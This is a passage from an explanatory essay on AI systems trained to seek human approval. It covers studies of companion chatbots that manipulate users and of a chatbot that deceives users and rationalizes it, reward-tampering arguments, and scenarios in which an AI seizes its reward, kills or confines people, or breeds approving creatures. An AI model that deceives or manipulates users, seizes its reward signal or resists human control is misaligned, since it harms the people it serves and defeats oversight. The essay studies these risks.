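In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A company that trained its chatbot to keep customers for months would therefore have some reason to drop the clumsier tactics. It might still keep the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest and drew few complaints.

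### Weeks of chatbot use

An extra minute and a half of chat does little harm. The extra time would matter more if heavy use made people lonely or dependent, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. By the end, the people who used the chatbot most each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

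But the participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month might both become lonelier and talk to it more, without either causing the other. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The results for voice, which the researchers did assign at random, are more surprising because the more engaging chatbot was not simply worse for people. People spent about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text. Yet for the same amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though these advantages faded among heavier users.

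A second month-long experiment found almost no effect on wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with its users and one that avoided doing so. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and social health showed no discernible difference. The relationship-seeking AI put people in a slightly better mood during conversations. This benefit shrank from one session to the next, but people remained attached to the AI after much of its appeal had faded.

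This is good evidence that a month with an affectionate chatbot does not harm most people, but weaker evidence that it does not harm a vulnerable few. If 2% of users had become worse off by half a standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average would have moved by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the experiment to detect.

Chatbots can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness because people felt heard. A system trained for approval will often get it by being kind or useful.

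### Company incentives and model goals

These chatbots could have produced the same results without wanting approval. Companion apps mostly make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners gain when people stay. Flourish, which never tried to keep people from leaving, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the study. That fits the explanation that business models make the difference, but one app isn't enough to establish it.

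A company's incentives could also shape a chatbot's replies in several ways. Developers might write a clingy character, or train the chatbot on engagement until clingy replies become common. But a chatbot might also have learned to imitate clingy lovers from fiction, with no encouragement from the company. De Freitas and colleagues observed only the replies, which could look the same in each case.

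The Llama experiment offers a little evidence about motives. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, it almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for what it described as their own benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces a model's reply, so this can't rule out a hidden desire for high ratings. But the behavior looks more like a habit of encouraging users and rationalizing it than a plan to get high ratings.

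What people can do about the motive depends heavily on whether it belongs to the company or to the AI. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in a few days because the company cared about complaints and the model did nothing to prevent this. If an AI wanted approval for its own sake and could stop people from replacing it, persuading its makers would no longer be enough.

These studies support the claim that training on approval pushes systems to tell people what they want to hear and to hide failures. Even weak systems with no long-term plans learned to do this, and users often rewarded them for it. The effects on real people were mostly modest, though, and there is no sound way to extrapolate from them to a superintelligence. Some of the problems might shrink with greater capability. An assistant that can always make the booking has no failed booking to hide, and one that gives excellent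 advice may have less need to flatter. But a more capable system would probably also be better at working out who is susceptible and what to say to them.

It would also have options that no chatbot in these studies had. Everyone who took part could close the window, and most had other people to talk to. When the companion bot begged them to stay or described grabbing them, they could say goodbye again and leave. We can't infer from their behavior whether an AI able to stop people from leaving would settle for flattery, confine them or find something else to give it approval.

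## Does the goal need living people, or would a substitute do?

An AI that flatters or confines people leaves somebody alive to give approval, but an AI could also meet its goal without people. If the goal is high numbers in a log, it can write the numbers itself. If the goal is responses from people, it may find something that takes fewer resources than a person but still counts as one under its goal.

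### Seizing the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably take control of the rewards. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

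Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box, assumed to be accurate, displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make it go up. In a more realistic version, which Cohen called the ultimate example of reinforcement learning, a person at a computer reports how happy they are with the world, and the AI tries to improve the world by that person's standards.

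The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. According to one hypothesis, μ_dist, the reward is the number on the box. According to the other, μ_prox, it is the number that reaches the camera. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict exactly the same rewards, so experience doesn't change their relative odds:

P(μ_prox | data) / P(μ_dist | data) = P(μ_prox) / P(μ_dist)

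In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe an experiment that would distinguish the two. The agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, because the software has always computed the reward from what the camera sees. That refutes μ_dist, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

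An invented example shows why the agent might want to run the experiment. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead, and it loses one step's reward by running the experiment. If μ_prox is true, the agent can then collect 1 instead of 0.6 on each of the other 999 steps, a gain of about 400. The experiment is therefore worth running if the agent thinks μ_prox has more than about a 0.15% chance of being true. An agent that planned only two steps ahead would not run it, because it would lose 0.6 on the first step and could gain at most 0.4 on the second.

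The argument relies on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person | It might think of the camera hypothesis and not care about it |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | Designers could make it avoid unfamiliar actions, even informative ones |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | An agent that knows only a small artificial world may have one |
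| The experiment costs little under either hypothesis | It costs too much for an agent with a short planning horizon |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough options can probably manage it | Sealing the agent in might provide such an argument |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one if winning is possible | It may not hold for an AI that is only slightly more capable than people |

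People mainly disagree about whether an agent that thought of the camera hypothesis would act on it. A monk can work out that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. Turner makes a similar point about a robot that people have rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. If the robot cares about rubbish being in bins, it has a reason not to press the reward button, because pressing it would teach the robot to care about the button instead.

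Cohen answers that an agent that can master unfamiliar tasks must be able to work out where reward comes from. Someone playing a new video game, for example, has to find out what scores points before they can play well. That seems right, but people can do this without wanting points after the game ends. Cohen thinks people are a poor comparison, because evolution gave them many desires they never had to learn from reward. Language models fall somewhere between people and an agent that learns only from reward. They learn to imitate human writing before anyone rewards them, and some of what they seem to want may come from that imitation.

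Cohen accepts that a program that had only ever seen chessboards would probably conclude that its rewards come from winning at chess, because the alternative explanation involves a computer, a memory cell and a whole world outside the game. He doesn't expect this to help with agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a detailed model of that world anyway.

Some designs avoid the problem by breaking one of the assumptions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an AI that is designed to maximize reward only within the current episode, while sealed in a room with a human operator. The paper proves that the AI would eventually get at least about as much reward as if the human were choosing its actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its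 reward as a means to its goal. Developers would have to choose such designs deliberately, and sealing an operator in a room with the AI would be inconvenient.

The argument also requires the AI to still be learning from rewards when it becomes powerful. Chatbots do most of their learning before release. A model that no longer receives rewards has no reward signal to seize, unless training has left it with the goal of getting one.

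### Why people would be in the way

Cohen and Hutter point out in The Conversation that an agent whose goal is to see a 1 through its camera could never be certain of seeing it for ever. It could always use more energy to reduce the risk of an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human damaging the camera. So instead of sitting harmlessly and watching the 1, it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth and win.

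This last step is open to doubt. An AI that wants only its own signal needs very little, so it might take a good battery and leave for deep space, where nobody would interfere with it. Extra protection also has sharply diminishing returns. If the risk of losing the camera is already one in a trillion, using all the energy on Earth could reduce it by no more than that. An agent that cares about nothing else would still have a reason to take the energy. But if it had a slight preference for leaving people alone, as an AI with a mixture of drives might, that preference could easily outweigh so small a gain.

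The danger would be greatest earlier, while people could still switch the AI off or restore the proper signal. At that stage, people would be the main threat to the AI's reward, and disabling them would do much to protect it.

*Reward button alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, applies this to a goal that seems to need people more. In its scenario, engineers connect a physical button on a wall to the reward function of a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does. A few presses get the AI hooked, as a few doses of an addictive drug would hook a person. People can then offer to press the button in return for work. For example, they might ask the AI to earn them a billion dollars, then press the button if lawyers and accountants find nothing wrong after a year of checking.

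Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because it works only until the AI can seize the button or manipulate whoever presses it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar point about dogs. A hungry dog obeys its trainer if it thinks that is the best way to get food, but it loses interest in obeying if it finds food spilled somewhere.

A person who can press the button can also refuse to press it, or can cut the wire or smash the button. A machine that presses it needs fewer resources and poses less risk to the AI. Byrnes therefore expects a powerful AI that wants the button pressed would probably want to wipe out most or all humans. It might instead "domesticate" them into a superficially human-like species of enthusiastic button-pressers.

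This makes an AI that wants button presses different from an employer who replaces workers with machines. The employer may not mind if the former workers go on living somewhere else. The AI would have a reason to worry about people who were still free, even if it no longer needed them.

### A robot at the button

Byrnes's AI wants the button pressed, which is different from wanting reward, just as wanting dinner is different from wanting its effects in the brain. A press is easy to notice and reliably comes just before the reward, so the AI can easily learn to want it. This is one of the more believable ways for an AI to acquire a goal about a human action, though it's less clear whether the action would have to be human.

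Some readers of the essay doubted that the AI would end up wanting this particular button. It might come to like red buttons in general. Byrnes replied that other buttons would soon disappoint it. In a simplified version of the learning rule he has in mind, the AI updates its expectations by

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the reward it expects from an event, r is the reward it gets, and α determines how quickly it learns. Suppose it expects 1 from any red button and α is one half. The first time it presses a lookalike it gets nothing, so its expectation falls to 0.5, then to 0.25, and soon to almost zero.

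If a robot presses the real button, however, r is 1 and the expectation doesn't change. The same process that teaches the AI to accept only the real button would also teach it that a robot works as well as a person, because the wire carries the same signal either way. A button that recognised human fingers would help for a while, but the AI's goal would then become whatever got past the recognition.

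Byrnes thinks it is hard to say what the AI would do if it gained power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or have a robot press it instead. This is hard to predict because the AI chooses a plan by generalising from what it has learned so far, and learns whether the plan was satisfying only after carrying it out. If humans had made every press so far, it might care that a human presses the button. It might even refuse to try a robot, as people sometimes refuse a drug that they expect to enjoy. People's survival would then depend on the AI never trying a robot, even though doing so would be very easy.

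### The chatbot Mink

With the reward button, it is at least clear what the AI has learned to want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to maximise engagement, and describe how far its eventual goal might stray from what its makers intended. Astral Codex Ten recounts four versions of the story.

In the book's toy example, which has no complications, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat day and night while expressing constant delight. With "one minor complication", it prefers synthetic partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built to be perfectly engaged. With "one modest complication", some odd inputs excite Mink's sense of engagement more than any conversation does, so it has its artificial partners send it gibberish for eternity. Opioids can similarly affect people more than the pleasures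 their brains evolved for. With "one big complication", Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones.

Mink's makers would not foresee this. During training, it would tell them it wanted good conversations with people, because that answer kept them happy. It might believe this, just as someone who had never heard of opioids could sincerely say she wanted only ordinary pleasures. Asking a chatbot what it wants, or testing it with a lie detector, can't reveal a preference for something it has never encountered.

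The preference for synthetic partners is easy to explain if Mink's goal resembles a score like Chai's, which counted whether a message came back. A program can send messages, doesn't need sleep and won't try to leave. The gibberish is less plausible because Mink's goal would have to concern its own reaction to a conversation rather than the conversation itself.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why Mink would prefer angry partners. They compare the preference to the peacock's tail, a useless burden that nobody could have predicted from knowing that evolution favours survival and reproduction. But the preference may be less strange than the book suggests, because a system trained on replies could learn to like angry people because they reply. De Freitas and colleagues linked anger, among other things, to the extra messages people sent to companion bots. This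 preference also matters least to whether anyone survives, since people can supply anger as well as software can.

### Whether Mink's tastes are a fair guess

Reviewers have complained that the book asserts more than it demonstrates. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objects that misbehaving AIs haven't had alien motives so far. They are trained on human writing, and when chatbots flatter users into dependence, the reason is familiar, since flattery keeps customers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that training makes some behaviour completely predictable, such as a chatbot answering four every time it is asked for two plus two. According to the review, a good outcome may require solving a much harder problem than that, but the book leaves the question open.

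In his Overcoming Bias review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that an AI's training could reveal nothing about what it would later want. A reader objected that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable, just as nobody could have worked out from human dietary needs that people would prefer ice cream to raw bear fat with honey and salt. Hanson replied that the book's case relies on people being unable to predict much about an AI's values, because if they could predict the broad features, they could build AIs whose broad features they liked.

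Both could be right about food, since people ended up with a predictable taste for sugar and fat and an unpredictable taste for ice cream. For someone in Mink's world, it matters whether "the partner is a living human" is a broad feature of Mink's goal or a detail. To people, it is about as broad as a feature can be. But if every partner Mink met in training was human, training never rewarded Mink for distinguishing humans from anything else. Today, many of the partners that AIs train with aren't human.

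### Substitutes that developers already use

Developers use reward models in place of human raters during training for much the same reasons an AI might replace people. A reward model is cheaper and faster than a human rater, is always available, and can grade many replies at once.

Williams and colleagues went further in the experiment with the Llama chatbot and had language models play all the users and give all the ratings. Suppose this training had left the chatbot with a final goal of getting thumbs-up from users, and it later filled a data centre with programs that pressed thumbs-up. It would seem odd to call this cheating, because every user it had met during that training was a program.

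However, the chatbot had already learned from a great deal of text in which chat participants are human, and the simulated users talked as if they were human too. It may have represented each of them as a human being. In that case, its goal would be about humans, even though no human had ever rated it. Both goals fit everything that happened in training, and a test with simulated users could not distinguish between them.

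Developers keep checking their substitutes against real people because they want products that people will pay for. An AI would do the same only if its final goal were defined over real people's responses.

### Inputs that score too well

Mink's preference for gibberish resembles a known problem with reward models. A reward model is most reliable on replies like the ones it was trained on. A system that searches hard for high scores will eventually find replies quite unlike those training examples, and the reward model will mistakenly score some of them highly.

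Imagine a system that, like Chai's, sends the highest-scoring of several drafts, and whose reward model is right almost all the time. The quality of its drafts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one draft in a thousand is a worthless piece of text that happens to score 2. If the system picks the best-scoring of n drafts, the average quality of its choice is

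0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

The first factor is the chance that no draft is worthless. The second is the average quality of the best of n ordinary drafts.

| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Average quality of the chosen draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

As the number of drafts grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but quality peaks at about 31 drafts and then collapses, which researchers call over-optimisation. With four drafts, the number Chai usually used, the reward model looks flawless. Past that peak, searching through more drafts makes the results worse because the highest-scoring drafts are those the model has mistakenly overrated.

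Errors like these may not be easy to find in real reward models. When Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select among 32 replies, stronger selection did not make the replies much more disempowering. But 32 replies is a small sample, and they all came from a well-behaved model. Engineers can also retrain a reward model once they notice its errors. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is less reassuring, since *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that it would not reliably stop a capable agent from getting near-maximal reward.

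Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Researchers can construct pictures that look like static to people but that a classifier labels as a familiar animal with near-total confidence. If an AI recognized "a delighted user" in the same way, and its goal was to trigger that recognition as strongly as possible, a person would be very unlikely to be the best trigger, because people are only a small part of everything a superintelligence could build.

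But gibberish could replace people only if the AI wanted its own detector to respond. A birdwatcher who finds a picture of an eagle stuck to the lens of her binoculars will peel it off, because she wants to see real eagles. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to be delighted could treat its detector's response to gibberish as evidence that the detector is unreliable, and so have a reason to repair it.

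### The smallest thing that could approve

Suppose the AI does care about human responses and isn't fooled by gibberish. It could still look for the least that counts as one.

One possible substitute is a living brain without the rest of the body. Another is an emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to think and react as that brain would. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, but a superintelligence might. Bostrom's recording of one blissful moment, played over and over, would be simpler, and a program that types "thanks" would be the simplest of these.

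Whether each of these would satisfy an AI depends on what its goal requires of a human response.

| Candidate | If the responder must have human cells | If it must really feel approval | If it must express approval in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dish of human skin cells | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| A living brain connected to a computer | Counts | Counts if it is conscious | Counts |
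| An emulated person | Doesn't count | Counts if software can have feelings | Counts |
| A repeating moment of an emulated person's approval | Doesn't count | Counts if software can have feelings and repeats count too | Counts |
| A program that types "thanks" | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

Even together, the three requirements don't ensure that a recognisable person survives. A dish of skin cells would meet the biological one, and a brain in a tank would meet all three.

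Getting responses from people takes far more energy than getting them from chips. A human body uses roughly 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain. A tiny chip can output "thanks" thousands of times a second on a small fraction of a watt. An AI whose goal was to get as many responses as possible would therefore make chips unless something in the goal excluded them.

Emulations are the hardest case because people replaced by them might survive in some sense that matters. If a program had someone's memories, friends and opinions, and could still refuse what it was asked to do, many people would say the person had survived, while others would say the person had died and left a good copy.

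An AI that wanted only approval would have little reason to run complete emulations, though. Memories of school, a taste for hiking and worries about a sister all use computing power, and most of them have no effect on whether someone approves of an answer. The AI could remove them and check whether the approval changed. After enough removals, the emulation might do little more than approve. The AI could also restart it just before it got bored, which isn't possible with a living person.

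### Whether "human" would hold firm

An AI may have a much clearer concept of a human being than the AIs in these examples have. Language models already handle everyday human concepts well, and their training data includes many arguments about whether robots, recordings and ghosts are people. If a superintelligence developed from such a model and its goal used the same concept of a human, it would reject the program that types "thanks" and the molecular smiley-faces for the same reason people do.

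This is the best reason to doubt that a human-response goal would lead straight to button-pressing robots. It applies much better to an AI that first learned about people from text than to one built around a small network like Chai's. It doesn't help if the AI's goal is the recorded signal itself, because an AI can understand that nobody pressed the button and still pursue the number.

Even a good concept of a person leaves some cases unclear, however. People agree that a shop-window mannequin isn't a person, but they disagree about emulations, brains in tanks, and how much anyone could change and still be the same person. An AI looking for the acceptable responder that needs the fewest resources would be drawn towards these cases. It could settle a doubtful case in favour of the option that needs fewer resources without misunderstanding anything, since people haven't settled such cases themselves.

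A firm concept of "human" would therefore do more to exclude crude substitutes than close ones. A living person with a normal body, a confined life and a drastically altered mind is human on almost any view. An AI whose goal required living human beings could keep billions of people in that condition.

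## What would life be like for people kept for their responses?

Suppose an AI's goal requires living humans, so that robots, recordings and programs don't count, and nobody can stop the AI. It would then spend resources on people, but only on the parts of their lives that produced responses.

Let B be the AI's daily budget, c the daily cost of keeping one person, and r the number of responses that person gives in a day. The budget supports B/c people, so the AI gets

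B · r / c

responses a day. The figures below are invented, with a budget of 1,000,000 units a day.

| Way of life | Upkeep (c) | Responses per person (r) | People supported | Total responses | Time between one person's responses, over 16 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives | 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 19 minutes |
| Confined lives | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 50 million | 2 minutes |
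| Beings bred or altered to respond | 1 | 5,000 | 1 million | 5 billion | 12 seconds |

The AI gets 10,000 times as many responses in the last row as in the first. Lower upkeep multiplies the total by 100, and more frequent responses multiply it by another 100. No ordinary person could keep responding every 12 seconds, so the AI would have to change people to reach that rate.

The same formula shows when the AI would pay for a particular comfort. If something adds Δc to a person's daily upkeep and Δr to their daily responses, providing it raises the total only when

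Δr / Δc > r / c

The more efficiently the AI collects responses, the less reason it has to use resources on comfort. If a daily walk outdoors takes one unit of resources, then for people living ordinary lives, the walk is worthwhile to the AI if it adds more than half a response a day. For confined people it must add more than 50, and for the altered beings more than 5,000, which would mean doubling what they already give.

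The AI would feed people and let them sleep, because they need both to respond at all, and it would treat any illness that interfered with their responses. It might also allow them some company, since complete isolation might make them unresponsive. But it would have little reason to spend resources on travel, privacy or visits to a sister in another city. Letting people refuse would take no resources, but each refusal would lose a response, so the AI would have a reason to remove that ability too.

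Raising children would use resources before the AI got any responses from them. Someone who takes 18 years to grow up and then responds for 40 would provide nothing for 31% of their life. The AI would gain by making children grow up faster and by no longer keeping people whose responses slowed with age.

An AI with a more demanding goal would give people more. If approval counted only when it came from someone who had read widely and compared the alternatives, the AI would have to provide books and time to read them. It still wouldn't provide anything that had no effect on people's judgement. The calculation also assumes that the AI wants as many responses as possible, and goals about proportions or particular people would lead to different results.

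### Creatures that approve of everything

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of AI development over several years that includes beings much like those in the last row. It presents its two endings as possibilities among many. In the "race" ending, the United States rejects China's offer of a treaty to pause development, and misaligned AIs gain control of both countries.

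For a while, people live very well. By 2029 most diseases have cures and nobody is poor. Many people only pretend to do their jobs, and others live on a luxurious basic income. An AI called Consensus-1 could already overpower them, but it is waiting until it is more certain of winning.

In 2030, the AI's factories and solar panels spread into the areas where people live, and it decides that people are too much in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival.

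The approving creatures appear only after this. By 2035, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like surroundings all day, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything. *AI 2027* describes them as being to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Their approval satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, an earlier American AI whose interests Consensus-1 partly serves.

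So these creatures aren't people the AI has kept alive, and approval isn't the AI's main goal. A note in *AI 2027* calls Agent-4's goals a "complicated kludgy mess" that roughly amounts to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and preserving and increasing the power of its collective. The note doesn't mention approval. Agent-4's drive for approval may be left over from training in which researchers approved of its work, though the scenario doesn't explain where the drive came from.

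In this story, a minor liking for approval is strong enough to make Consensus-1 fill some offices with enthusiastic creatures, but not to make it save any people. It could easily have spared a few thousand, but ordinary people would have disapproved of a great deal by then. The scenario is informed guesswork and could easily have ended another way, so it illustrates how such a drive could be satisfied but doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

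### What breeding did to chickens

Corgis descend from wolves, but farm animals provide better measurements of what happens when breeders select for output. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are a particularly clear case. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, the modern industry began with a 1945 competition called "Chicken of Tomorrow", whose winning lines breeders crossed to produce the first commercial hybrids. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six. Breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern bird's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a line left unselected since the 1950s.

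*The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cites a comparison in which a 2001 breed weighed 2.67 kg at 42 days and a 1957 breed weighed 0.54 kg. The newer birds reached about 1.8 kg in 32 days, while the older ones took more than 100 days. Figures in *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* also imply that a 2005 breed needed about a third less feed per gram gained than a 1957 breed.

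This harmed the health of some of the birds. Their muscles came to grow faster than their hearts and lungs, which can leave the birds short of oxygen and prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. In one comparison of two strains, the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. However, fast growth doesn't inevitably make a bird's circulation fail, according to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*.

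The birds that produce the next generation carry the same genes for growth, but breeders also need them to reproduce, and the two traits conflict. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that farmers have increasingly restricted these birds' feed, and that their body fat has fallen by about half in 30 years.

Chicken breeders had nothing to gain from weak hearts or hungry parent birds, and a dead broiler is a loss. They accepted the harm because the extra meat was worth more. An AI that altered people to make them respond more often could likewise harm them without wanting to.

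Better welfare also takes more resources. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a slower-growing bird, reaching slaughter weight at 56 days instead of about 35, would need 27% more feed energy. If better conditions raised people's upkeep by 27% without affecting their responses, an AI with fixed resources would get 21% fewer responses in total. Farmers sometimes accept such a loss because customers or the law demand it, but an AI that cared only about responses and that nobody could regulate would not.

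Breeding also has limits. The same study estimates that a broiler growing as fast as its biology allows would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's birds. A superintelligence could redesign bodies and brains directly instead of waiting for useful variations to appear, but its living humans would still have to eat. Most of the savings would probably have to come from cutting back on things like housing, travel, schools and hospitals.

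The more important difference is that a chicken's feelings don't have to be good for its meat to sell. If an AI's goal counted only approval that people actually felt, selecting for output would also select for approving feelings. Dogs are therefore a closer comparison in some ways, since people keep them largely for how they behave towards us. But being fond of dogs' responses evidently doesn't stop people from harming them. *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people castrate and confine dogs, and breed them into shapes that cause chronic pain.

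### Whether they would be happy

A smile or a click can accompany almost any feeling. People smile at a joke or at a boss they dislike, and they would smile at an armed guard who told them to. An AI that wanted the outward response would therefore induce whatever state of mind produced it with the fewest resources, which could be contentment, fear or hardly any feeling at all.

Keeping people content would be useful to the AI, because happy people are less likely to rebel, hurt themselves or fall ill. If misery made people respond less, the AI would have a reason to prevent it, just as a farmer has a reason to prevent disease. This is probably the best argument that the kept people would not suffer terribly. But the broilers show that animals can be productive and unhealthy at the same time. The AI might also leave people able to feel pain, because pain helps keep them from injuring themselves.

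A person who pressed a button thousands of times a day might feel little about it. An AI that altered people to respond faster might remove their boredom, and with it their curiosity and most of what they used to think about. Their lives could then have very little in them, even if they didn't suffer.

A goal about felt approval still leaves most of the day uncounted, so it may not be much safer than other goals about responses, even though approving of something is usually pleasant. If a confined person gave 500 approvals a day and each lasted five seconds, they would take up about 40 minutes in total. The rest of the day would matter to the AI's goal only as far as it affected those minutes.

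An AI that wanted approval might even have a reason to make people's lives worse between responses. A starving person will approve of a plain meal more warmly than someone who has just had lunch, and people can be very grateful when pain ends. If relief produced more approval than comfort did, the AI would gain by keeping people in need of relief. Changing the goal to count how people feel all day would remove this incentive, but the AI would then have a goal about happiness rather than responses.

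### Whether contentment would be enough

Even if the AI kept people content, many of us would find their lives disturbing. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment helps explain why. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, and once inside you wouldn't know they weren't real. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, apparently because they want to actually write a book or have a friend, not just have the experience of doing so.

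But some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the life people already have. If you learned that you had always been in the machine and knew nothing about your real life, you might well hesitate to leave. The kept people's experiences also need not be false, since the creatures in *AI 2027* may be looking at accurate readouts of real achievements. But their lives contain almost nothing besides approving, while a person in Nozick's machine could at least seem to have a fuller life.

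Another worry is adaptive preferences, wants that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. A woman whose family kept her out of school may say she never cared about education, but this is poor evidence that missing it did her no harm. People whom an AI had confined for years might similarly say they were satisfied, and mean it.

Nearly all wants adapt to circumstances, so adaptation alone is a poor reason to distrust them. Someone who loses the use of their legs may come to love a life they would once have dreaded, and outsiders have no business telling them they are mistaken. It matters more whether the person can find out about alternatives and change their mind. The AI's captives could do neither, and the AI would gain from the wants it had shaped. That is a good reason to distrust their satisfaction, though the satisfaction may still be real.

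This worry applies much more to people the AI has altered than to beings it has bred. Corgis descend from wolves but aren't frustrated that they don't live like them. Similarly, a creature that had only ever wanted to look at readouts and approve of them would not have lost an earlier life or betrayed earlier wishes. If something is wrong with its existence, it must be that its life is poor or that the AI killed billions of people to make room for it.

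The altered beings would still matter morally. People don't lose their claim to decent treatment because of a severe learning disability, dementia or how they came to exist, and a being that can feel pleasure and pain has some claim whether or not it counts as human. Any rescuers therefore couldn't simply get rid of the altered beings, but giving them richer desires would mean changing them against their current wishes, much as the AI had changed people before.

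Someone who judged the world by its total happiness might prefer the last row of the first table to the first row. The last row has a million beings instead of 10,000, and it would contain far more pleasure if approving felt good to them. Most people would hesitate to call that an improvement, partly because none of the million could have a friendship or finish a piece of work. Even if total happiness did rise, that would be no consolation to the people who died or whom the AI altered to achieve it.

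### The pets of a kind owner

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even with a kind owner. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, under which one agent dominates another if it can interfere in their choices without having to respect their interests or opinions, even if it never does. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the people living in luxury in 2029 are already in this position, and the AI Consensus-1 kills them a year later.

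A friendly AI might interfere with people only when doing so was good for them. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only when people can effectively resist it. He thinks people would be unfree even under an AI that was certain never to want to harm them, if it had the power to. He concedes that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits.

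The best reply is that a life without this kind of freedom can still be worth having. Small children can't resist their parents' power, and many of them are happy. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and the need to avoid extinction would presumably be one. His argument also applies to any superintelligence that people can't control, so it doesn't distinguish an AI that cares about people from one that cares only about their approval.

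That distinction would matter a great deal to the pets. A kind owner wants a dog to be well and will take it to the vet even though it hates going. An AI that wanted only approval would take it to the vet only if the visit led to more approval in the end.

Sparrow also expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. This would benefit an AI that wanted approval, since people who feared it and knew what it liked would have good reason to show approval. Keeping people dependent and a little afraid would be an easy way to raise r, unless the AI's goal counted only sincere approval.

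### Suffering on a large scale

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering inflicted deliberately, suffering that occurs naturally, and suffering that is a side effect of a large project. An AI with a human-response goal would be most likely to cause the third kind.

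The number of sufferers could be large because such an AI would have a reason to keep as many responders as its resources allowed. If the AI's alterations in the invented example left one being in a hundred in severe pain, 10,000 would suffer, as many as the entire population living ordinary lives in the first row. If the pain didn't reduce their responses, the AI would have no reason to use any resources to relieve it.

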